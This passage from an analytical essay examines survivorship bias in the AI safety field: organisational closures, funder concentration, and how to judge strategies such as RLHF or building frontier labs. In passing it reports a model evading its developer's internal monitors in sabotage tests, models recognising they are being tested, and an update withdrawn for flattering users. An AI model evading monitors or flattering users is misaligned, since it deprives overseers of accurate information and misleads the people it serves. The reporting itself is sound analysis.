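The method also assumes that every closure is equally likely to be listed, and that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Both assumptions are doubtful here. Anyone who compiles a list of AI safety closures will include the Future of Humanity Institute, which was famous, but a three-person group that ran out of money in 2017 may not be on any list. The genealogy also probably used the growth analysis as a source. Both problems make the lists overlap more than independent lists would, so the estimate is too low. However, the growth analysis's table covered only technical groups and so left out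 grantmakers like the FTX Future Fund, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

The first estimate of nine endings is still almost certainly too low. AI Safety Support and the Center for AI Policy bring the five names to seven, and OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, another entry in the 2024 Graveyard, makes eight. It isn't plausible that only one more organisation or team has ended in the field's whole history. Nine is better read as a minimum, and the lists give no good basis for a maximum.

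### Who keeps count

The people who do this work mostly do it on the side. *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* (2024), a funding proposal on the small-grants website Manifund, says that its lead author and a collaborator made the first survey unpaid and failed to get retrospective funding for it. He proposed to cover shutdowns in the next one. A later donation of $10,000 paid for part of the 2025 edition, and Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, also supported it.

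The surveys have improved as a record of endings. According to *Methodology*, which explains how the 2025 edition was made, the team asked people from most of the silent and inactive agendas whether it had missed anything. But it spent only about two hours on each entry. The surveys grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 800 in 2025, and the team expects that making a list in this form by hand will eventually become impractical. The team also stopped collecting funding figures, which would have helped show whether an agenda lost its money before or after its results disappointed people.

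Advocacy and policy groups have the worst coverage. All three Shallow reviews leave them out, and the growth analysis's table of 45 non-technical organisations has no column for closures. The genealogy does cover policy, but its compiler missed the Center for AI Policy. This matters for the belief that research is a better use of money than advocacy, because nobody can compare the failure rates of the two from these lists.

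### Why endings leave few traces

An organisation that closes usually loses the people who could explain why. Someone who has just lost a job or started a new one has little reason to spend a month writing about the old one. The explanation for AI Safety Support's closure was nearly lost this way. *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, posted after the group had already been on pause for a while, gives the reason for its own brevity: "if I wait till I write a longer explanation, it will not happen."

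Some work was never public. The Shallow reviews rely on public information and leave out private documents and chat groups, so they can't track projects such as the research that MIRI decided in 2018 not to disclose. The 2024 editors also acknowledge that they miss exploratory research, meaning anything without a manifesto. If a researcher tries an idea for six months and drops it before writing it up, the reviews have no entry to move to a Graveyard.

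Null results disappear in a similar way. An experiment that finds no effect is harder to publish than one that finds something, and researchers may not think publishing it is worth the trouble. Since the surveys track public outputs, a team that spent a year showing that a method doesn't work but never published looks the same as a team that did nothing or one that succeeded and kept the result private.

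Grant refusals remove projects even earlier. Funders generally publish the grants they make but not the applications they reject. Most rejected projects never ran, so even a complete archive of refusals would mainly be evidence of which projects funders expected to do badly.

These gaps distort the record in different ways. Secrecy and name changes can hide successes as well as failures, but unpublished null results hide only failures. If theorists and experimenters differ in how often they publish their failures, the two kinds of research will seem to fail at different rates. It isn't obvious which would look worse. A theorist can often write a paper about why an approach is stuck, whereas a failed training run may leave nothing to publish.

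Legal agreements mostly hide the reasons people leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the terms became public, the company said it would not enforce them and released former staff. The departures from its safety teams that spring were public, but the agreements discouraged the people who knew most about the reasons from explaining them.

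## What ends a safety organisation, bad ideas or lost support?

Four closures are documented well enough to test whether safety organisations close because their work is poor. If closures depend little on quality, lasting ten years is only weak evidence that an organisation does good work.

### An institute with money it couldn't spend

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, but not because it ran out of money. Open Philanthropy awarded it £13.3 million in 2018, and the institute left a large part of that unspent. The donation behind the grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. A statement on the institute's website attributed the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty, as Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

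According to the institute's final report, Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), from 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring, and many of its researchers left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One administrator had invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

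Sandberg worked at the institute, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. The faculty may have had reasons he leaves out. But he also blames the institute for putting too little effort into university politics and for several serious missteps in communicating with other parts of the university. It also kept an informal structure for too long as it grew to about 40 people.

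None of this suggests the research was bad. The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and is now the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The team had shared a host and much of its culture with the rest of the institute, so leaving may have saved it. However, a large team with a fashionable subject was also better placed to leave.

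Sandberg thinks the institute did well partly because it tolerated eccentrics, held few planning meetings and cared little about credentials. Those habits probably also made conflict with a university more likely, so the closure wasn't purely bad luck. Someone comparing the institutes still inside universities may conclude that conventional ones do better research, when they may only be better at getting along with their universities.

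### A bankruptcy and a late reply

The FTX Future Fund ended because its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in November 2022. He later went to prison for fraud. Grantees lost the money they were expecting, whatever the quality of their work, and some had to return money they had already received.

The size of the loss is less clear. The genealogy dataset compares a pledge of about $160 million with $18.7 million in payments and presents the gap as a warning about promised money. But the pledge covered all the fund's causes, while the $18.7 million includes only the AI safety grants that the compiler could itemise, so the 12% ratio doesn't show how much of its pledge the fund paid. The dataset also gives a broader estimate of about $32 million for AI safety, but calculating the share paid would require adding the fund's grants to every other cause.

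More than a third of the itemised money, $6.6 million, went to the research lab Redwood Research. Redwood survived, but it also received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and another $5.3 million in 2023. So although the collapse hit grantees regardless of merit, the survivors may still be a selected group, because other funders influenced which grantees could continue.

When AI Safety Support announced an indefinite pause in 2023, it said lack of money was one reason but not the only one. Its head later added burnout. A commenter thought money was the only cause, since people who don't get paid tend to leave.

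The group had run out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants. A few days after the announcement, the group's head learned that the fund had delayed its decision because it was short of money. A private donor who could have paid for another year had held back, mainly because of the delay. The donor assumed that the fund had plenty of money and so must have doubts about the group.

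The group's closure shows very little about the quality of its work. The head reasoned that the fund would already have rejected a weak application, which is plausible but only an inference. Users praised the group's services in the comments, but those who had found them useless had less reason to comment. The clearest lesson is that the donor mistook one funder's cash shortage for a judgement on quality. If the fund had explained the delay, the group might have survived.

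### The advocates who ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 after running out of money, and its case is harder to judge. It wanted Congress to require licences for the most advanced AI, and it also promoted smaller measures such as protection for whistleblowers. In two years its staff met with congressional staff more than 400 times, and congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills.

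A former staff member who set out to explain the closure had assumed that funders were broadly against advocacy, but came to think while writing that this was too strong. Several people who knew the funders said the group's own mistakes mattered more. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early.

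The writer still thinks that funders demand too much of advocacy groups and that funders' staff, who mostly have research backgrounds, favour what they know. The answer to whether the group had done any good was "we don't really know". Nobody the writer spoke to thought it had done more harm than good, but people may have been reluctant to tell a former employee that it had.

Merit probably played some part in this closure, since a funder could reasonably hold the staffing problems against the group. But a research institute could have had the same problems, so they are weak evidence about whether advocacy works.

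### Is research a better use of money than advocacy?

The former staff member estimated that about 2.5% of spending on AI safety went to direct advocacy, or roughly $20 million out of $800 million a year. Both the share and the total are very uncertain. They put total spending between $400 million and $2 billion and were 90% confident that advocacy's share was between 1% and 15%. Spending on direct advocacy would be $4 million a year at the low ends of both ranges and $300 million at the high ends.

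The staff figures are also rough. The group's director estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and the writer thought five was more realistic. More than ten fellowships trained people for research, and none trained them to go directly into advocacy.

Advocacy has been tried so rarely that it would have few successes even if it succeeded as often as other work. Suppose funders make 400 grants of equal size, 10 of them for advocacy, and one grant in ten of either kind succeeds. The field will have 39 successes from other work and one from advocacy. Someone who counts successes without counting attempts will think advocacy hardly ever works.

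Like Muehlhauser, the funders instead base their case on the risk of harm. Advocacy could turn AI safety into a partisan issue, or help pass a flawed law that stays in force for decades, since Congress rarely repeals laws in full. Funders also worry that a weak group will use up congressional staff's attention for the subject. The former staff member took the first two dangers seriously, but replied that AI was entering politics anyway and that advocates could work with both parties or write expiry dates into their bills. The staff member also thought that a good event was more likely to increase a politician's interest than to use it up.

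A higher bar for advocacy therefore makes sense, but how much higher depends on the chance of harm, which is mostly guesswork. As before, a grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and no chance of harm is worth 40 units. An advocacy grant with a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm needs a 60% chance of success to match it, because (0.6 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 40. If the chance of harm is only 5%, a 45% chance of success is enough.

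If funders overestimate the chance that advocacy will fail, the best advocacy proposals they reject are better than the weakest research proposals they fund. The shortage of surviving advocacy groups would then be a reason to fund more of them. But if the funders' estimate is right, good judgement would produce the same shortage, so we can't tell whether they are right by counting the surviving groups.

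Tax law also makes advocacy harder to fund, whatever its merits. Gifts to American groups that mainly lobby aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money set aside for charity) can't give to them at all.

There may also be too few good applicants. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, staff at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) attribute many of the field's gaps to a lack of promising applications. The gaps they list include policy work and advocacy in countries the field has neglected.

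Research may still be a better use of money than advocacy. The best argument for this is the risk that advocacy backfires, but the Center for AI Policy's closure is almost no evidence of that risk. As far as its former staff member could tell, the group's work neither backfired nor clearly succeeded.

### How few people decide

Even the Future of Humanity Institute owed its start to one man, James Martin, who provided its first funding and argued for it in Oxford. The field now has many more donors, but most of the money still passes through one organisation. The estimates in the table come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which leaves out most government money and may count some grants twice.

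| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

Coefficient's share is falling even though its giving has more than doubled. But the funders are less separate than they appear in the table. Coefficient's AI money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2026 Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round.

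A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to the organisation's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that one programme officer can practically decide whether a grantee survives, because often no other funder could replace the money. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars runs a firm that advises large donors and would gain if they spread their money more widely, a conflict of interest he acknowledges.

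A simple model shows a drawback of his proposal to have several large funders. Suppose half of all organisations are good, and each funder backs 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An organisation survives if at least one funder backs it.

| | One funder | Three funders, judging independently | Three funders, two copying the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good organisations that close | 20% | 0.8% | 20% |
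| Bad organisations that survive | 20% | 49% | 20% |
| Share of survivors that are good | 80% | 67% | 80% |

With three independent funders, almost every good organisation survives, because one fails only if all three miss it. But nearly half the bad ones also find a backer. Lewars discusses this danger and thinks a handful of professional funders who compare notes could contain it. If they compare notes too closely, though, they become the case shown in the last column. AI Safety Support's private donor was in effect copying a decision that another funder hadn't yet made.

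In this model, survival is better evidence of merit when there is only one funder, provided the funder's mistakes are random. But a real funder's mistakes probably have a pattern. If a dominant funder wrongly thinks one kind of work is useless, nearly all the organisations doing it will close, including the good ones. People who then study the survivors will learn the funder's opinion and may mistake it for a fact about the work.

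Open Philanthropy's choices did have a pattern before it changed its name. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* lists work that Open Philanthropy was not funding, or not funding fully. The list includes most work on agent foundations, which fell below Open Philanthropy's bar. It also includes many think tanks outside the United States, which didn't want to seem under American influence, a problem unrelated to the quality of their research.

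### Do careful funders track merit?

Grantmakers can reply that judging merit is their job. They read the plans, talk to the staff and see results before they renew a grant. The Center for AI Policy's former staff member knew of no funder that had dismissed the group without at least a brief evaluation. Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, citing Redwood's record of starting research agendas that others took up. If these judgements are mostly right, survival is good evidence of quality, and the field is correct to learn from the organisations that lasted.

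There is probably a good deal of truth in this. A funder that has followed a team for five years knows things about it that no outsider could learn from a list of closures. However, the funder's money also helps produce the results that later justify renewing the grant. Redwood might have achieved less on a smaller budget, and a team that Coefficient turned down might have achieved more with a grant.

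Funders also say that merit isn't the only thing they consider. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets, and it says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Lewars quotes it as saying that it can usually point other donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures makes in AI safety. If that is right, some organisations are short of money even though the field's largest funder rates them above others it supports.

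In 2026, problems with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process stopped some applications that its evaluators had recommended. That October, the fund also withdrew a recommended grant because it objected to the recipient's public statements. The fund may have had good reasons, but an observer who saw only that the money had stopped might have blamed the research.

A fair test would compare the scores grantmakers gave applications with what the projects later achieved. It would have to include projects that one funder refused and another funded, because there is no way to tell whether refusing a project was a mistake if it never ran.

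### Do survivors choose the next survivors?

A safety team inside a frontier lab depends on a single backer, as OpenAI's dissolved teams did. Independent organisations may also come to depend on the labs, through their employees' wealth. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a *TechCrunch* estimate that Anthropic's employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares to charity and that the company would add roughly $53 billion in matching gifts. If 1% of that $76 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $760 million, about three-quarters of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

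Anthropic's seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. In its filing, the company calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled who will get the money. A separate company fund holds another 5% of the shares. The value of both depends on the share price.

Little of the employees' money has arrived. Pollard reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant.

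In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicted that the employees would favour groups that test models, do alignment research or propose rules that companies can live with. It predicted that MIRI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to development, would get little. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient. But the pattern could arise without anyone acting in bad faith, because people tend to give to organisations they know and whose approach they share, and someone who thought it wrong to build frontier AI would be unlikely to work at Anthropic.

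If donors favour whatever is already common, an approach that gets lucky early can stay ahead. Suppose two approaches are equally good and each starts with one organisation. Donors then found new organisations one at a time, choosing each approach with probability equal to its current share of the field. In the long run every split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one approach ends up with at least 90% of the organisations. Later observers would probably look for a reason the other approach failed.

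Some lab money is already reaching the field. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, may be the second-largest funder of AI safety in 2026. One of OpenAI's co-founders runs the foundation's programme on AI risks. By 1 November the foundation had published neither a list of grants from that programme nor a way to apply for AI safety funding. Lab employees may also start the next organisations, since Coefficient is looking for founders and thinks many people at frontier companies could do more good as founders.

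Other evidence suggests that labs will also support groups that don't suit them. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports political candidates who favour AI safety regulation. That is twice the former staff member's estimate of what the whole field spent on direct advocacy in a year, so a frontier lab now pays for a large part of the campaign to regulate companies like itself. The employees' own gifts may do less to support this kind of campaign, because some of their shares will go into donor-advised funds, which often can't give to lobbying groups.

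Some organisations are trying to stay independent of AI companies. METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the branch because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. In October 2026, Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures would, by default, donate any stakes they acquire by investing in AI companies to a malaria charity.

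If safety organisations that accept lab money can pay much higher salaries, those that refuse it may lose staff and eventually close. A later observer could easily conclude that independence had been a bad strategy.

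## Can anyone tell a successful safety strategy from a failed one?

Nobody can directly measure how much a safety organisation has reduced the risk from AI, so even a complete list of organisations, with the reason for every closure, wouldn't show which strategies work. The disasters the field worries about haven't happened, but they might not have happened even without its work. People therefore judge by what they can see, such as funding, publications and influence on the frontier labs.

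Levitt and March describe a similar difficulty in ordinary organisations, which learn by comparing their results with a target. Managers can change how they measure success or what level they aim for. Groups often want different things from the same project, and new leaders tend to judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did. When a policy fails, its supporters are inclined to think nobody pursued it vigorously enough, while its opponents think it was wrong.

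Observers can disagree about whether a fall in observed misbehaviour is progress or a warning sign, as they did after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026. OpenAI presented the model as significantly safer in higher-risk situations than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra* stressed that the new model could also evade OpenAI's internal monitors in tests of sabotage. It argued that a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better "is exactly the scary combination".

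### When almost everything succeeds

Superstitious learning happens when people draw a convincing but wrong lesson from experience about how their actions affected the outcome. Levitt and March expect it when results hardly depend on what an organisation does. In very good times, only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure, so organisations credit their success to whatever they were doing. In very bad times, nothing works, so they keep changing their routines in search of one that does.

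Suppose a routine is equally likely to be good or bad. The table shows how much an observer can learn from its results.

| | Ordinary times | Very good times |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a good routine | 60% | 97% |
| Success rate of a bad routine | 40% | 95% |
| Chance that the routine is good, after ten successes | 98% | 55% |
| Chance that the routine is good, after a single failure | 40% | 38% |

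In ordinary times, ten successes in a row are strong evidence that a strategy works, but in a boom they are almost no evidence, and one failure is more informative than all ten. Undersampling failures is therefore most harmful then, because it leaves out the cases people would have learned from.

If the growth analysis is right that the number of people in technical AI safety organisations has grown by about 24% a year, an institute that doubled its staff in three years has roughly kept pace with the field. Its leaders may still believe that it grew because of their management style or choice of research.

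An organisation's targets can also make its strategy look more or less successful than it is. Levitt and March's account implies that an institute that always tries to beat its latest results will succeed or fail almost by chance, because its target is never far from its current performance. If it still uses goals from 2016, when the field was tiny, it has probably met them every year since. Organisations that compare themselves with the average of their peers are likely to stay above it or stay below it. A frontier lab that takes more precautions than its competitors will look good by this standard even if every lab takes too few.

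### What the field measures instead

Funding, headcount and survival all depend heavily on funders, and a group that had solved its problem might sensibly close.

Citations are closer to the research itself. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) used the rate at which a paper gathers citations to test whether AI models could recognise good research. The models available then were quite bad at predicting it, but Mahajan and colleagues suspected that citation speed was a flawed measure. In AI safety, papers on crowded subjects have more potential citers, while a paper that leads everyone to abandon a dead end may get few citations because nobody is left working on the subject.

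These measures also depend on one another. Funders look at citations, new money pays for staff, and staff write more papers. An institute that does well on every measure may have had one piece of good luck rather than several independent successes.

Defenders of the field can reply that only intermediate results are possible so far, because nobody can have prevented a global disaster if AI has not yet been powerful enough to cause one. They can add that there are now government institutes that test models, independent evaluators and many more trained researchers, all of which may matter a great deal later. Sceptics answer that companies had commercial reasons to study and control their own models, so much of this might have happened without the safety field. The two sides mainly disagree about what would have happened otherwise, and counting papers or staff doesn't help much to settle that.

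### Was reinforcement learning from human feedback a success?

RLHF is the best test case, because no other safety agenda has spread as widely. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked closer to what they wanted, so nobody had to write a rule defining a good backflip.

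With a language model, people compare two answers to the same question. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices. A common version assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A scores one point higher. Developers then train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

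RLHF could be called the field's greatest success. Safety researchers had long worried about how to give a machine goals that people can recognise but can't write down, and RLHF gave them a practical method. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original model, which had 175 billion. Other researchers adopted it quickly. Papers on RLHF in the genealogy dataset increased about 71-fold between 2021 and 2025, compared with about 11-fold for AI safety papers in general.

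Christiano defended the work on RLHF in 2023. He argued that researchers needed to try the simplest plausible method before they could study harder problems. He also thought RLHF had only a small effect on the speed of AI development, since companies would have found other ways to make their models useful.

Critics say that RLHF mainly made products usable. A model trained only to predict text is awkward to talk to and may answer a question with more questions. RLHF helped turn such models into assistants, including ChatGPT, whose popularity attracted money and competitors to the industry. If faster development increases the risk, RLHF may have done harm, even though it is the safety field's most widely used invention.

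Training on human ratings rewards answers that people like, even when they're false. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. A more serious limit is that raters can't reliably judge work they don't understand, and the field worries most about systems that will produce such work.

Both sides can accept nearly all of these facts. They disagree about whether companies would have found a substitute for RLHF, and whether making today's models behave well helps with much more capable ones. The growth in papers would look the same whichever side was right. RLHF clearly works as engineering, and it makes current systems less likely to help with harmful requests. No one knows yet whether it reduces the risk of losing control of AI, so the evidence doesn't justify calling it the "greatest success".

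Labs' adoption of a safety method is better evidence that they care about safety when the method requires some sacrifice. Labs had good commercial reasons to use RLHF, so its spread doesn't show that safety arguments persuaded them. By contrast, OpenAI says that monitoring its models for misaligned behaviour uses a substantial amount of computing power. This suggests that the company takes the danger seriously, but not that the monitoring works.

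### Can experts recognise good safety research?

Experienced researchers may be able to recognise promising work before its results are known. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much such researchers agree, to test whether AI models could match their judgements. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

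Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Afterwards, a researcher still agreed with people outside the discussion about as often as chance would predict, unless the researcher felt strongly confident, in which case agreement was 68%.

Baig and colleagues limited the benchmark to clear cases. They kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, and they estimated that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. This figure is weak evidence of how often researchers agree in general, because the selection removed most of the hard cases.

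Some of the disagreement came from haste. Going by the discussion transcripts, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of cases. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the raters had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, so people with more time might agree more. But more reading time might not help much where the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise (23% of cases), or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently (another 21%).

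The labels record which proposals researchers prefer. They don't show which projects would have worked, let alone reduced the risk from AI, because the study didn't carry any of them out. Suppose each researcher picks the truly better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 77% when p is about 0.87 or about 0.13, so we can't tell from agreement alone whether the researchers are very good judges or reliably wrong. It's hard to believe that experienced researchers are usually wrong, but they could share a few mistaken beliefs. All ten came through either the MATS fellowship or the Constellation research centre. If the field has learned a false lesson, people from the same few places may agree partly because they all learned it.

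Fable 5, another Anthropic model, scored highest of the AI models, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points either way, and nearly all the models were within the range of chance. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents. If the lowest score wasn't just noise, that model disagreed with the researchers more often than it agreed, but the benchmark can't show whose judgement was better.

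Models do much better when experiments produce a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave eight open-ended AI research problems to models and to 24 human experts. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent did the coding. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human attempts with about 43% as much computing for experiments. This made it 2.3 times as efficient, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

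Even here, the conclusion depends on the measure. Frontier models have improved much faster since December 2025 when measured by efficiency, doubling about every three months instead of every 14. But Sherburn found that final performance on the tasks kept doubling every 14.6 months, with no change in the trend.

One of TASTE's developers predicted, in replies to comments on LessWrong, that models will by default get much better at research with clear metrics, because benchmarks for it are easier to build. The developer was uncertain how well this skill would carry over to research without such metrics. If it carries over poorly, safety agendas that produce scores will advance faster than those that don't, and later observers may think the faster agendas were better ideas from the start.

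### Four years without a catastrophe

AI has not caused a global catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT's release. This is some evidence that the danger is smaller than pessimists think, but its strength depends on what they predicted.

Suppose one person thought the risk of catastrophe in those four years was 10% a year, and another thought it was 0.1%. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 0.9⁴ = 66% on the first view and 0.999⁴ = 99.6% on the second. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now give the second a probability of about 60%. But many people in AI safety expect the worst dangers only from systems much more capable than today's. They also predicted years without a catastrophe, so those years aren't evidence against their view.

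If pessimists explain every safe year by saying that AI isn't powerful enough yet, no amount of experience could prove them wrong. They could answer this objection by saying in advance which abilities they think would make AI dangerous and what they expect to see first. Optimists about safety work have a similar problem, because four safe years can't show that the work was the reason.

The selection effect is even stronger for human extinction. Nobody would be left to look back on it, so everyone who checks the record will find that humanity has survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers disagree about whether to correct for it, and by how much.

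Developers face a smaller version of this problem when they test a model. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Two reasons for caution are that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and that monitoring has gaps.

People often misread failures that do little damage, even though these should be especially informative. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied near misses, which are events that could easily have ended badly and didn't because of luck. In one scenario, a manager skipped checks on a spacecraft, which then developed a fault but completed its mission because the sun happened to be in the right position. People rated the manager about as highly as one whose spacecraft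 had no trouble. Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew about earlier near misses took more risks than those who didn't, apparently because the danger felt smaller.

RLHF also had a near miss. In 2019 OpenAI researchers were using it to adjust a small language model when a coding error reversed the reward. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce it. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the training run had finished.

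The researchers fixed the error and published an account of it, which is how people are supposed to treat near misses. But the model was harmless mainly because it was weak, and the same error in a much more capable system might have mattered a great deal, so the episode doesn't prove that developers catch their mistakes. If one such accident in twenty would end in disaster, there is a 60% chance that the first ten will all end harmlessly, and by then the people involved may feel safe.

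### The argument from safe technologies

Optimists often argue from earlier technologies. The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have both argued that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies. LeCun's examples in a 2023 debate included writing, which Socrates feared would damage people's memories, and trains, whose speed supposedly made it impossible to breathe. On this view, warnings about AI are probably exaggerated too.

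The examples of needless panic are all technologies that turned out to be acceptably safe. Airships carried passengers until people concluded they were too dangerous. Some food additives caused cancer, and some pesticides did serious harm to people and wildlife. Nobody cites these technologies as examples of needless panic, because their critics were right. A list of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false, just as a list of surviving companies can't show how often a strategy fails.

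To support his argument, LeCun would need a list of technologies that people warned about, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Most of the warnings might still prove wrong, which would support his argument. But some technologies became safe because people listened. Steam boilers used to explode often, and engineers and governments responded with better designs and inspections. Someone who looks only at modern boilers might mistake the early warnings for false alarms.

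A list of technological disasters would be just as selective, so people who fear AI can't just cite Chernobyl instead of the printing press. Even an unbiased list might not settle much. In the same debate, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that AI is unlike earlier technologies because it could design improved versions of itself. LeCun answered that people had said this about computers 50 years earlier. If Bengio is right, the safety record of trains has little bearing on AI.

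### Does a good record of predictions help?

People in AI safety can point to their own record of predictions. In the summer of 2015, a small community was already arguing that AI might soon transform society, and some of its members staked their careers on this. Most businesses and many computer scientists paid the idea little attention. OpenAI didn't exist yet, and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters with roots in that community, made accurate predictions about AI progress in 2025. Their main error was to underestimate how much AI companies would earn.

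This record deserves weight because these people published their views long before the event, whereas it's easy to find someone who guessed right once the outcome is known. They were also right about something most experts missed, which suggests that their way of reasoning about AI had some merit.

Some selection still affects whose predictions people remember. The Extropians, a futurist movement of the 1990s, also extrapolated from trends and first principles to make bold forecasts, many of which did badly. Few people now cite them as a reason to distrust futurists. Someone judging this style of reasoning would need to count both groups' forecasts.

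Predicting that AI will matter is also different from knowing how to make it safe. Chris Olah and Nate Soares both took advanced AI seriously in 2015. Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which builds frontier models. Soares, who leads MIRI, co-wrote a book arguing that anyone who builds superhuman AI will cause human extinction. These strategies conflict, so the two men's early foresight can't be evidence for both.

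## Does the success of frontier labs show that safety-minded people should build them?

Five years after its founders left OpenAI, Anthropic sells some of the world's most capable AI models, and in November 2026 it listed its shares. Its success shows that people who worry about AI can build a leading AI company. It's much harder to tell whether the world is safer because they did, though someone choosing between Olah's path and Soares's could easily take Anthropic's success as evidence for Olah's.

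### What the strategy needs to be true

The best argument for building a lab is still the one Anthropic gives, that some safety research is possible only on frontier models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a new model that could work on hard problems for a long time. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited access. A university couldn't have discovered these failures because it wouldn't have had the model.

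A leading lab may also influence people who would ignore a small institute. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a post on LessWrong, describes what its author thinks was the field's plan in 2024. Safety advocates would invest heavily in Anthropic, which could do research, pioneer voluntary commitments and earn them a "seat at the table". The commitments would give researchers time to get AI systems to help solve the remaining problems. A commenter thought this was the plan of people around the Constellation research centre, not of the whole field.

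Many researchers want to work on the best models, so a careful lab that builds them can also hire people who would otherwise have joined a less careful one.

Starting a safety-minded lab reduces the overall risk only if the lab's greater safety lowers the risk by more than the added competition raises it. Suppose the first company to build very powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 10% if it is a safety-minded lab. If a new safety-minded lab has a 30% chance of being first, the overall risk falls from 20% to (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 20) = 17%. But another competitor may make every company hurry. If hurrying adds more than 3 percentage points to the risk at each company, the overall risk ends up higher than 20%.

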